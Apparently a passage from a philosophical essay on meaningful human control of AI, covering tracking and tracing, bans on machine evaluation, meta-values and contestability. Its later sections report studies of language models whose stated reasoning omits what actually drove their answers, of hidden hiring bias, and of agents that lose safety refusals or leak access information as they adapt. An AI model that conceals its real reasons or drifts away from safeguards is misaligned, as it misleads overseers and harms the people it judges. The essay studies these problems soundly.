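Tracking and tracing are still some way from an engineering specification. In 2021, thirteen researchers at Delft, including van den Hoven, tried to close the distance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. They brainstormed ways to satisfy the two conditions, grouped their ideas, and arrived at four properties that a system of people and machines should have:

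1. It has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and it stays within that domain.
2. The people and the AI agents in it have appropriate and compatible representations of what they are dealing with.
3. Each person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI agents do to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

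The first property adapts the car industry's concept of an "operational design domain", which lists the conditions under which an automated car can drive itself, such as certain kinds of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones. A hammer can injure a person as well as drive a nail, but people ought to use it only for nails. Users can rely on common sense and their own responsibility to use a hammer properly, but the researchers think the designers of an AI system should state what it ought to be used for as well as what it can do.

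One of their two test cases is an imagined hiring system. Applicants record answers to set questions, and a program scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Engineers trained the program on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer receive any explanation of them.

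The system does badly on all four properties. Nobody has asked whether an employer ought to judge conscientiousness from a face, even if a program can produce a number for it. The employer cannot tell whether the program's "creativity" score measures anything like what she means by the word. She really controls only the pass mark, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for how the program calculates the scores. No explicit link connects a rejected applicant to anyone who knowingly accepted the old performance reviews as the measure of a good employee.

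The properties are useful as questions for a design team but harder to use as requirements, because the team must still make the difficult judgement of what counts as "appropriate" or "compatible". The first property also assumes that someone has already decided what the system ought to do, so a company could write a clear moral domain for its hiring software without consulting any applicants.

### Two meanings of "reason"

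Veluwenkamp (2022), one of the thirteen, argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A driver at the school crossing who believes that the road is clear has a motivating reason to accelerate, but if a child has stepped out, the driver has a normative reason to brake.

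Later work on the theory had mostly assumed the first meaning. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for instance, rank reasons by how close they are to an action. A driver's intention to steer right is close, her plan to get home is further away, and her goal of doing well at work is further still. Veluwenkamp points out that intentions, plans and goals are not normative reasons, and that people can be mistaken at every level.

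He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because the theory's appeal comes from Fischer and Ravizza's work. An addict with an irresistible craving acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes it will make her feel better. But she lacks control because she cannot act on her good reasons to stop. A car that followed its driver's mistaken intentions would have the same defect.

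This reading creates a problem with some moral theories. A reason is agent-relative if it essentially refers to the person who has it, as when someone ought to visit a woman because she is his mother. Otherwise, it is agent-neutral. Classical utilitarians believe everyone always has the same moral reason, to bring about as much happiness as possible, so for them all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

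Veluwenkamp then argues that a theory of meaningful human control should tell people who is responsible when a system causes harm. Supporters of the theory say that tracking helps to do this, because the people whose reasons a system tracks are the ones in control of it. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, the operator's reasons are also the designer's and everyone else's, so tracking cannot identify who is in control. Veluwenkamp concludes that the theory conflicts with classical utilitarianism and with many other forms of consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong.

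Veluwenkamp sees three ways to avoid this problem. Supporters can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but then a theory meant for engineers depends on one side of an old dispute in ethics being right. They can say that systems should track motivating reasons, which always belong to particular people, but then they can no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or, as Veluwenkamp prefers, they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing.

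This objection weakens the original theory only a little. His evidence that tracking assigns responsibility comes from later papers on automated driving, and in 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already relied on tracing to identify a responsible person. But the objection does change what tracking means. A car can respond to the normative reasons at a crossing without responding to anyone in particular.

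Kozlovski doubts that systems should track only normative reasons. If a passenger wants his car to flatten a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, the car should probably refuse. But suppose a gambling addict asks his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons to stay away, yet many people would object if the car refused. Somebody has to decide when a machine may overrule its user's bad reasons, and distinguishing between two meanings of "reason" doesn't settle that.

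### Choices that reasons do not settle

Kozlovski's main objection applies to both meanings. A system that tracks reasons has to identify the relevant ones, weigh them and act on the result. He argues that the result often favours no single option, and that the theory has no instructions for such cases.

His standard example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person has to choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither has to be better for her, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice, but for many people it would not. Kozlovski also mentions more serious cases, such as a patient who must choose between an operation that will prolong his life but leave him in severe pain and a shorter life without pain.

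Kozlovski argues that none of the existing ways to specify tracking deals with this. Veluwenkamp's normative reasons are often the ones that leave the choice open. A moral domain like the one Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose can exclude some reasons, but those that remain may still not settle the choice. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale can support a rule for conflicts, for example that a distant reason such as safety overrides a close one such as the driver's wish to steer left. Such a rule helps when one reason should clearly win, but not when neither option is better than the other.

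A medical program that always recommends one treatment would conceal the problem. A setting in its software would settle the choice between less pain and a longer life the same way for every patient in the same position. Either choice is reasonable, so the program would not go against anyone's reasons. But an engineer's arbitrary setting would replace thousands of decisions that patients could have made for themselves.

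Philosophers disagree about why reasons can fail to settle a choice. Some think the cause is vagueness. If "better for the patient" has several legitimate meanings, people can settle the matter by choosing a more precise one. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that besides being better, worse or equally good, one option can be "on a par" with another. As Kozlovski reports her view, a person facing such options can commit herself to one, and her commitment creates a new reason that makes it the best choice for her. People partly shape who they are through such choices.

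Chang has turned this into a proposal for AI design. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) reports her complaint that current systems treat every option as better than, worse than or equal to another. She would add a fourth output that hands the decision to a human, and she calls this "the parity model of AI". McCusker Institute's *Artificial intelligence and value alignment*, a notice for one of her talks, distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty. An uncertain machine can look for more data, but that will not help a patient whose options are on a par. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, the project has a British government grant for AI safety research.

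The proposal has people decide where their standards are still unsettled. A doctor or patient would decide only the cases in which the machine had found no best option, which seems a better use of human attention than approving every recommendation. A supporter of the vagueness view could use the same design, since on that view somebody still has to choose the more precise meaning.

But the machine has to identify a hard choice before it can hand it to a person, and to do that it must already weigh the reasons correctly. If it classifies a hard choice as an easy one, nobody finds out. Someone must also decide whose commitment counts. The patient seems the right person to choose between pain and a longer life, but an employer and two job applicants see the choice between those applicants differently.

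### Wrongdoers in control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that meaningful human control does not protect against evil controllers. They imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons and to the facts she cares about, which meets the tracking condition. She understands the weapon and knows that others will judge her, which meets the tracing condition, so the attack is under full human control even though it is a crime.

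Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. A person can control a tool and still use it to do wrong, as a burglar does with a crowbar. Control is worth having even then, because a court has somebody it can fairly convict.

The admission is hard to reconcile with their definition. They require a system to respond to the human *moral* reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and they accept that specifying those reasons means taking a moral position. A wish for an unlawful advantage does not seem to qualify as such a reason. The example works if tracking means responding to motivating reasons, since the commander has one. It fails on Veluwenkamp's normative reading, because the facts count against the attack and the weapon does not respond to them. The theory would then offer some protection against evil controllers,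 but only because a system that obeyed its commander perfectly could fail to be under meaningful human control.

### Tracking and control over standards

How far tracking lets people set, understand and revise a standard depends on which kind of reason a system tracks.

If a system tracks motivating reasons, somebody controls its standard. The car's behaviour, for example, changes when the council changes its mind about the crossing. But the theory leaves largely open who should have that control. A hiring program that followed its manufacturer's idea of a good employee could satisfy both conditions even if the recruiters who used it and the applicants it scored had no influence on the criteria.

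A system that tracks normative reasons applies a correct standard, but that standard may not belong to any person. Veluwenkamp imagines a weapon that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties, and uses it to show that we cannot identify who is responsible for a system from the fact that its goal is admirable. The example raises the same difficulty for control, because the weapon could apply its standard perfectly even if nobody could change it. Kozlovski describes tracking as a version of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on the right values. That description is accurate if the reasons being tracked are normative, but a well-aligned system may still be outside human control.

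Tracing only partly makes up for this. It ensures that someone can understand what the system does and knows that she will have to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also expect her to be able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. But she could do that by switching the system off, as Amazon's executives did, even if she couldn't correct its criteria.

The theory comes closest to control over standards in the third row of the table, where people change their minds and the system has to change with them. To meet that test, a designer would have to decide in advance who may revise the criterion, how the change reaches the machine and how quickly. The designer would also have to check that people's reasons are shaping the system's behaviour, rather than the reverse. If a recommender system gradually leads its users to want what it already offers, its outputs will match their reasons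 closely even though the system has shaped those reasons.

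## The view that machines should not make evaluations

Tracking, tracing and human approval are all ways to control a system that already has a task. Scott Robbins thinks people should first ask whether a machine ought to have the task. In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), he argues that every existing attempt at meaningful human control falls short because it skips this question. He thinks people should not leave evaluation to machines.

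He has stated this ban in narrower and wider forms. His thesis, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), rules out any output that requires an explanation. It adds, as a hypothesis, that these outputs are evaluations with morally significant consequences, such as a judgement that leads the police to detain someone. But that year he also told Delta, the university's magazine, that machines should not make judgements about beauty, and in a 2023 talk, also called *What Machines Shouldn't Do*, he said they should produce only descriptive outputs. The wide ban would rule out a program that picks films for its users, since it makes evaluations, but the narrow one would probably allow it because a bad pick rarely harms anyone.

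Robbins's main example is a security camera. Robbins would allow software that watches an airport to report that a man is loitering, defined, for example, as staying within a two-metre area for more than two minutes. A guard can check this against the recording. The software could also report that the man is alone, but not that he is suspicious, because that is for the guard to decide.

Calling someone suspicious has consequences. If residents of a white neighbourhood keep phoning the police about "suspicious" strangers, each stranger has to deal with the police, and people who look like him learn that they are unwelcome. If the residents' only reason is that the strangers are black, Robbins thinks they should answer for using the word. A supervisor can likewise ask a guard why she stopped a traveller. If she stopped him because software labelled him suspicious, she may not know the reason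 for the label.

Dividing the work in this way gives people control over the standard as well as each case. If an airport decides that nail-biting is only a sign of nerves about flying, its guards can start ignoring it the next morning without anyone retraining a model. Robbins does not mind if the descriptive software is opaque, because a guard doesn't need to know how a program recognises a gun in an image if she can see the gun there herself.

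### Testing a verdict

He argues that nobody can find out how well an evaluating machine works. Suppose the software flags 100 travellers as suspicious and the airport wants to know how many of the labels were correct. The airport could search all 100, but an innocent man may behave suspiciously and a smuggler may look relaxed, so the searches would show only how well the software predicts smuggling. The airport could ask experienced guards, but that would measure agreement with the guards, who may share a prejudice.

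Companies that build recommender systems want to find items that are good for the user, and they often use purchases to measure whether they have succeeded. Marius Bartmann points out in *Reasoning with Recommender Systems?* (2023) that a purchase does not show that the recommendation was good, since the system may have manipulated the user into buying.

A critic could answer that people test evaluations all the time. A university has no independent measure of a good essay, yet it compares its examiners' marks and corrects examiners whose marks are far from the others'. Robbins could reply that examiners who disagree also discuss their reasons, and that the discussion sometimes shows the dissenting examiner to be right. Without that discussion, the university would know only which examiner was unusual. This seems a good reply, but it makes the argument about testing depend on whether machines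 can give reasons.

### Moral agency

Robbins also argues that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. To call a man suspicious is to claim that others have reason to be wary of him, and someone who makes that claim carelessly deserves blame, but a camera can't deserve blame. In his thesis, he also rejects building moral reasoning into machines as a solution, partly because he finds it implausible that anyone could verify that such a machine's outputs were ethical.

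This argument is odd because if only a moral agent can evaluate, then a camera that outputs "suspicious" has not evaluated anyone, and Robbins is forbidding something that never happens. He can answer that the label is still harmful because, as he told Delta, it primes people to think badly of the person. The guard treats the label as a judgement even though nobody has made one.

A company might try to supply the missing agent by appointing somebody to adopt the machine's verdicts as her own. She would then be vouching for a standard she could not state, like Kozlovski's executive Herbert, who could not explain why his program had rejected April. But this objection is more about opacity than agency. If she had written a simple points system for job applicants herself, she could reasonably stand behind every score, even though a computer did the adding. Robbins's argument is therefore much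 stronger against trained models than against evaluative software in general, and in 2020 he said he had opaque methods especially in mind.

### Machines that change what people value

In *Recommending Ourselves to Death* (2023), Robbins describes a cycle in which a recommender system adjusts to what people watch and buy, while its recommendations shape what they think is worth watching and buying. The system's makers have to give it something measurable to maximise, such as clicks or time on the site, and none of these is the same as what is good. The cycle can therefore change people's standards in ways that nobody chose. He notes that YouTube changed its algorithm explicitly to expand its users' tastes.

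He gives the example of 26 July 2022, when the *New York Times* still had stories about Ukraine on its front page, while Google News showed him none specific to the war. An editor and an editorial board decide what goes on the newspaper's front page, and readers who disagree know whom to blame. He does not claim that the newspaper is the better judge, and he mentions its unchecked reports about Iraqi weapons.

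Descriptive outputs can change people's values too. A bathroom scale displays only a weight, yet it may lead its owner to care more about being thin. If a camera reports loitering 300 times a day, a station manager may begin to see standing still as a problem. Robbins's best reply is that the manager can see what the camera has measured and can still ask whether it matters, whereas a label such as "suspicious" already includes a judgement that it does. This is a difference of degree, and its importance depends on how much machines shift people's judgements, which experimenters have begun to measure.

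A recommender can also rank items without using any evaluative words. Robbins must count ranking as evaluation for his argument to cover recommenders, but then his ban extends to search engines, and people could hardly use the web without them. The narrow ban avoids this result but gives up most of the argument about tastes.

### The considerations behind a verdict

Robbins argues that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and that current AI cannot provide those considerations. Suppose two editors reject the same manuscript, one because its main argument fails and the other because she dislikes the author's surname. Only the first has evaluated the manuscript well, even though both reached the same verdict. Descriptions are different, because if a program reports a gun and there is a gun, the report is correct however the program arrived at it.

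Robbins argues that better explanations would not be enough, because anyone checking a machine's explanation must already know what a good one would be. If an army knows which reasons would justify killing a suspect, it can write them down as rules and does not need machine learning.

Robbins's dilemma holds only where people know all the acceptable reasons in advance. People can often recognise a good reason that they could not have listed beforehand, as a teacher does when a pupil defends an unusual reading of a poem. That condition may hold for some military targeting, where a commander should perhaps not accept a novel reason from a machine anyway.

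### Reasons from language models

Large language models can write reasons for almost any verdict, so they seem to supply what Robbins says is missing, but those reasons are not always the ones that produced the verdict. Researchers call stated reasons faithful if they actually produced the output. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent.

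*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, describes a similar problem in hiring. Karvonen and Marks asked several language models to screen résumés, and varied the details that suggested an applicant's race or sex. When they added realistic information about the employer, the models favoured black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12 per cent between groups, though the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

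Other results are more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models whether one thing was larger than another and then reversed the question. Some models answered yes to both and argued plausibly for each. This happened in 13 per cent of cases for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found in 2025 that models struggle to hide what they are doing on tasks they can't solve without writing out the steps. Newer models may do better still. But a model can sort résumés without writing out any steps, so evaluation may be one of the tasks where stated reasons are least reliable.

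A hiring manager might not care what caused the model's output as long as the reasons it gives are good. She can check whether an applicant really lacks the experience that the model mentions and whether the job requires it. She is then making the evaluation herself and using the model as a source of arguments. This seems to respect the purpose of Robbins's ban, if not its wording. Karvonen and Marks's result shows how this could go wrong. Almost every applicant has some weakness, so a model could give a true and relevant reason for each rejection while rejecting one group more often. The manager would discover this only by comparing many cases.

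The reasons people give for their decisions are not always the real ones either. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. A researcher can check a model's stated reason by running the model again on the same résumé with a different name, which is impossible with a recruiter who remembers the first one. Robbins could reply that a recruiter is committed to the reason she gives, while nobody is committed to a language model's reason unless a person adopts it. If a recruiter rejects a man for a gap in his employment, her colleagues can insist that she treat the next applicant the same way, and can blame her if she doesn't.

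### Whether "loitering" is descriptive

Robbins's line between description and evaluation is harder to draw than the camera example suggests. A commuter who stands on a platform for ten minutes is waiting, but people call it loitering when they think someone has no good reason to be there. Robbins himself told Delta about people loitering where "they maybe shouldn't be standing around", so "loitering" looks like a thick term by his own classification.

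The software can leave out the evaluative word and report only that a man has stayed within two metres for two minutes. But somebody still chose those numbers, and chose to report people who stand still instead of people who run. Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2022) argue in *Mapping Value(s) in AI* that rule-based approaches to AI have to consider the many ways technical systems embed norms and values. Robbins's ban is such a rule, and it covers only the words the software outputs.

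Robbins's best answer is to admit all this. The two-minute rule does carry a value, but a person wrote it, any guard can understand it, and the airport can change it to five minutes. People therefore control the standard, which was the purpose of the ban. However, this answer changes the test, because an output is now acceptable if people have set a criterion they can state and check, whether or not that criterion is free of values.

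An airport could try to treat "suspicious" in the same way, by replacing it with a list of features such as being alone, wearing a mask and biting one's nails. Whether this can work depends on whether a thick term can be separated into a description and an attitude towards whatever fits the description. Some philosophers think it can. Others, including John McDowell and Bernard Williams, doubt it, arguing that someone who did not grasp the point of the evaluation could not tell which new cases the word applied to. A ski mask is alarming in a bank but normal on a ski lift, and a person who knows why masks alarm people can judge one worn at a bus stop on a cold day without consulting a list.

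Robbins seems to assume that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a concept like "suspicious" can be separated when he writes of the descriptive content that grounds an evaluation. Yet his argument may be stronger if they can't be. If no list captures what "suspicious" means, the camera's reports can only be evidence, and a person has to make the judgement. But then the guard cannot fully write down her standard either. Her employer has to teach it to her through examples, which is also how engineers train a classifier. Guards can at least argue with one another about an example and change their minds, and the airport's managers can learn from the argument what the airport's standard has been.

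### Thresholds

Even a plainly factual output can depend on a value judgement. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to decide when their evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) showed that scientists also make value judgements earlier in their research, for example when pathologists classify borderline tumours in laboratory rats.

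Robbins's thesis discusses a program that listens to emergency calls and detects voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. Suppose such a program scores each call from 0 to 100 and sounds an alarm above a certain score, and that 100 out of 10,000 calls involve a cardiac arrest. The following figures are invented.

| Alarm threshold | Arrests detected | Arrests missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
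| 50 | 90 | 10 | 400 |
| 80 | 70 | 30 | 50 |

With the lower threshold, the program detects 20 more cardiac arrests and raises 350 more false alarms, or between 17 and 18 for each extra arrest. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the city has and who else needs them. The program's output is purely descriptive, since it reports either "cardiac arrest" or nothing, but whoever set the threshold weighed lives against wasted ambulance journeys.

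Robbins anticipates much of this. He goes through the program's possible errors and says people need to know about them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A health authority can use the table to make that decision, and can change the threshold the following year. Nobody could draw up such a table for "suspicious", because there is no agreed fact against which to count the errors.

The program could also report its score and leave the threshold to the dispatcher. Richard Jeffrey made a similar proposal in his 1956 reply to Rudner, arguing that scientists should state probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. But Douglas's point about borderline cases still applies, because whoever labelled the program's training recordings had to decide whether each unclear case was a cardiac arrest. Those decisions affect every score, and the health authority can't undo them by moving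 the threshold, so people have only partial control over a descriptive machine.

### Predictions of human judgement

Software might get around the ban by predicting how people would evaluate something instead of evaluating it. For example, the camera could report that eight out of ten guards would call a certain man suspicious. This is a claim about the guards, and the airport can test it by asking them. Similarly, an anthropologist who reports that a community finds a food disgusting has not called the food disgusting herself. The prediction seems to pass both tests in Robbins's 2023 talk, which require that an output need no justifying explanation and that people be able, in principle, to prove the machine effective. This matters for current AI because developers often train language models using a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

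Robbins could reply that whether people have delegated an evaluation depends on how they use the prediction. If a guard treats it as a report of her colleagues' opinions, she still has to make up her own mind. If the airport automatically stops everyone whom eight out of ten guards would suspect, the prediction serves as the verdict. That verdict may be unjust even if the prediction is accurate, because an accurate prediction of prejudiced guards repeats their prejudice. This reply is sensible, but it means that nobody can tell whether people have delegated an evaluation without looking at how they use the output.

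Such a prediction is also based on people's past judgements. Robbins gives the example of gaps in a CV. Employers often held these against applicants, until critics pointed out that this favoured men, who have historically taken little time off to care for newborns. A program trained on the older decisions would repeat the mistake and still score well on any test that treated those decisions as correct.

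## The view that standards must stay open to revision

A program trained on old hiring decisions can preserve a standard that employers have given up, while one that keeps learning after its release can drop a standard that people still hold. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, Van de Poel (2023) argues that people therefore need control over how a system changes, in addition to good initial design.

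### How a system can lose its values

Van de Poel says a system "disembodies" a value if it once embodied that value but has adapted itself so that it no longer serves the value in normal circumstances. Designers can prevent some unintended results by taking more care, but they could not reasonably have foreseen others, and some depend on future events and choices. Van de Poel thinks AI systems are especially prone to both disembodying values and producing unintended results, because the artificial agents in them adapt without human help. He adds that engineers would not need to build a system that learns if they could predict how it would develop.

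In 2023, van de Poel could say only that such a loss was easily conceivable, but experimenters have since observed something like it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. In one, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its experience. Nobody attacked the agent or retrained its model. Beforehand, it refused 99.4 per cent of harmful requests in a standard test. With these notes, it refused only 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

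In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave personal assistants the ability to rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, and compared each with a copy that could not change. The assistants that could change completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison. They also failed safety tests that the unchanging copies passed, for example by disclosing access information that the recipient didn't need. The researchers had revised the tasks to find such failures, so the results show that the problem can arise without an attacker but not how often it does. Van de Poel's definition concerns normal circumstances, and the coding agent comes closer to meeting it.

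### Meta-values

Most values people want AI systems to serve, such as fairness and privacy, concern what a system does in a particular case. Van de Poel places these at the "object level". He proposes adding meta-values, which limit how a system may change over time, and suggests reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency.

Suppose a company's hiring program learns every month from recruiters' decisions about whom to call. In January it treats men and women alike, but by June it ranks men higher because recruiters have called more of them. Reversibility means that the company can go back to the January program. Van de Poel suggests that a system could regularly store copies of itself to make this possible.

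The company also has to notice the change, perhaps by running the same test résumés through each month's version. It may still struggle to decide which earlier version to restore. When Shao and colleagues trained small models on coding tasks the models had set themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, so no stored version would have stood out as the last good one.

Transparency requires some understanding of how and why the program changed, so that the company can choose an acceptable version and prevent the same change from happening again. Van de Poel wants both this understanding and explanations of important individual decisions. The company might know why its program changed between January and June but still be unable to tell an applicant why it rejected her.

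He says less about the other two meta-values. Adaptability presumably matters when no earlier version is acceptable. If the January program penalised career gaps and the company now thinks that was wrong, engineers have to create a version that has never existed. Accountability would mean that somebody has to answer for letting the program learn from recruiters for five months without checking it. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, applied to a system's history.

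Van de Poel wants engineers to build meta-values into a system as hard constraints that it cannot alter as it learns. He does not include fairness and the avoidance of harm among these constraints. He thinks it very unlikely that people will ever want unfair or harmful systems, but what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context, and people are more likely to change their minds about it. He also rejects giving machines moral reasoning to supervise their own development, partly because the added complexity could cause further surprises.

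The coding agent shows how hard it is to make a value immutable. Its underlying model stayed the same, but it lost almost half its refusals because the notes around the model changed. Freezing one part of a system does not necessarily preserve the value that the part serves. Reversibility is easier to protect than a habit of refusing, because engineers can keep a backup that the agent has no permission to change. This is another reason, besides van de Poel's, to reserve immutability for meta-values.

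### Collingridge's dilemma

Van de Poel's proposal addresses a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

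Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could predict its effects on air quality or social life. Decades later people knew the effects, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, expand its use and embed it in social and economic life. Those same steps entrench it, so people lose control of it as they learn what it does.

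Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can find a mistake quickly and fix it, both at little expense. He did not think better forecasting could solve the problem. He therefore distrusted projects such as nuclear power stations, which take years to build, tie up a lot of capital and need specialised infrastructure. He also warned that a bad forecast can make itself come true. If an energy industry builds extra capacity in case demand grows, consumers adjust by using more, and the expansion then seems to have been necessary.

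Van de Poel applies much of this advice to software in his meta-values. Software is in one respect easier to control than a car, because a company may be able to restore an earlier version in an afternoon. But a program that keeps learning can be harder to predict, even after years of use, because each change makes some of what people know about it out of date.

Croy objects that Collingridge's advice is expensive to follow and that nobody can tell in advance how much to spend on correctability. In 1908, engineers could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution because they did not know it would be a problem. People can be sure that they will make mistakes, but the mistakes may be too small or rare to justify the expense. Croy also argues that if prediction is impossible, people have no reason to prefer the correctable option. He thinks people have partial knowledge of most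 technologies' effects, and he recommends only that developers include some correctable options among those they pursue.

This objection seems less damaging to van de Poel than to Collingridge. Keeping old versions of a program is usually cheap, and experiments now give companies some reason to expect that learning agents will lose values. The objection has more force against monitoring, because the company with the hiring program has to choose what to test for each month. It will probably test for bias against women, but it cannot test for a bias that nobody there has thought of.

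### Experiments and the chainsaw

Van de Poel regards the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society because nobody can foresee all its effects. On this view, people should ask whether it is acceptable to try the technology, instead of whether the technology is acceptable in itself. They have to tolerate some risk, and they need rules and institutions for experimenting responsibly.

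The comparison with experiments places heavy demands on whoever introduces the technology. Patients in a drug trial normally consent and can leave. Job applicants may not know that a hiring program is judging them, and can avoid it only by giving up the chance of a job.

People can correct an experiment only if the system lets them intervene. Engineers often try to prevent intervention for the sake of safety. Van de Poel's example is a chainsaw with a lock-out switch above its rear handle. The chain runs only if the user presses both the switch and the handle, which takes two hands, so he is much less likely to saw one off. Van de Poel accepts this design because the gain in safety is worth the loss of freedom.

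In many other cases he wants designers to leave a system open to deliberate human intervention, which he calls "human indeterminacy". He distinguishes this from the "technical indeterminacy" of an algorithm that changes by itself. Human indeterminacy lets people respond to surprises. It also lets users, including future ones, follow priorities that differ from the designers', which he thinks is desirable for democratic reasons. It may also make misuse more likely, but he replies that the risk is sometimes worth taking and that designers should decide case by case how much human indeterminacy to allow.

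He gives no general rule for these decisions, but the chainsaw example suggests that designers give up little by closing off a choice when the harm is permanent and people are unlikely to change their minds about whether it is bad, as with losing a hand. People still disagree about what makes a good job applicant, so the case for leaving hiring criteria open to revision is much stronger. The UN group's draft on autonomous weapons similarly separates the two kinds of indeterminacy. It restricts a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters but allows people to change them.

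### The power to challenge an output

The people who notice that a standard is failing are often the system's users or the people it judges. Designers make a system contestable by giving these people the power to challenge its outputs.

In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) consider users who cannot independently check a system's outputs. They propose that designers supply "defeaters", information that gives a user reason to doubt an output. An undercutting defeater indicates that the system is unreliable in this case, while a rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong.

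In 2025, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman argued that designers have a duty to make systems contestable for their operators, because operators need this control to answer for the decisions. One of their cases is a risk algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used. Suppose such a program flags a parent's claim for childcare benefit as possible fraud. A warning that the program has seen very few families like hers would undercut the flag, and bank statements showing that she paid the nursery could rebut it. To have control, an official needs access to such defeaters and the authority and mental capacity to act on them.

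The philosopher Joel Walmsley suggests that people can have the means to challenge an output even when nobody understands how the system produced it. The parent can do this with bank statements, which count as evidence however the program works. A traveller whom a camera has labelled "suspicious" would find it harder, because no document could show that the label is wrong.

According to TU Delft's *Give people control over AI systems that impact their lives*, the design researcher Kars Alfrink favors contestability because governments can use it to keep improving their systems and because it respects people's autonomy. Collingridge likewise wanted to involve people who are usually left out of decisions about technology, though Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected.

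A successful challenge changes only one output, and the program will probably flag the next parent like her. People gain control over the standard only if the agency looks for patterns in the challenges and somebody has the authority to change the criterion. This depends at least as much on the agency as on its software. Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, similarly want to look beyond a system's features to the culture of the organisation using it. Even a responsive agency would hear only from people who had time to complain and knew that a program had judged them.

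### Whether meta-values can be immutable

Van de Poel wants meta-values to be immutable, but they are standards too. Building them in seems to place one set of standards beyond revision so that people can revise the rest.

One reply is that a rule can be fixed for a machine but still open to change by people. Van de Poel wants to stop a system from losing its meta-values as it learns, which does not require stopping a legislature from replacing them. This seems the most sensible reading, but it means that the protection is only as reliable as the people who can remove it.

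Another reply is that some fixed rules protect people's power to change everything else. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. Reversibility could play a similar role, but it can also conflict with other values. Suppose a woman asks a company to delete her data, and the company retrains its program without it. The stored copy of the old program still reflects her data, so restoring that copy would partly undo the deletion. A later parliament might reasonably decide that privacy matters more than reversibility here. It would be better to prevent the machine from changing its meta-values but allow people to change them through a slow and public process.

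Reversibility also provides no criterion for deciding when to go back. If the hiring program ranks people who have changed careers higher in June than it did in January, it may have lost a value or learned something useful. The company needs an object-level standard of good hiring to decide which, and van de Poel leaves those standards open to revision. He can reply that the company should use its best current judgement and change its mind later if necessary. But recruiters may prefer the June rankings because they have got used to them, and a stored copy of the program does not preserve their earlier judgement.

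### What a stored version cannot restore

Suppose a hospital adopts a program that reads scans and keeps learning. Over five years, the hospital lets most of its radiologists go and buys new scanners. Then it discovers that the program has become worse at detecting tumours in older patients, and it restores the original version. But that version was safe partly because radiologists checked every scan, and most of them have left. The original version also may not work with the new scanners.

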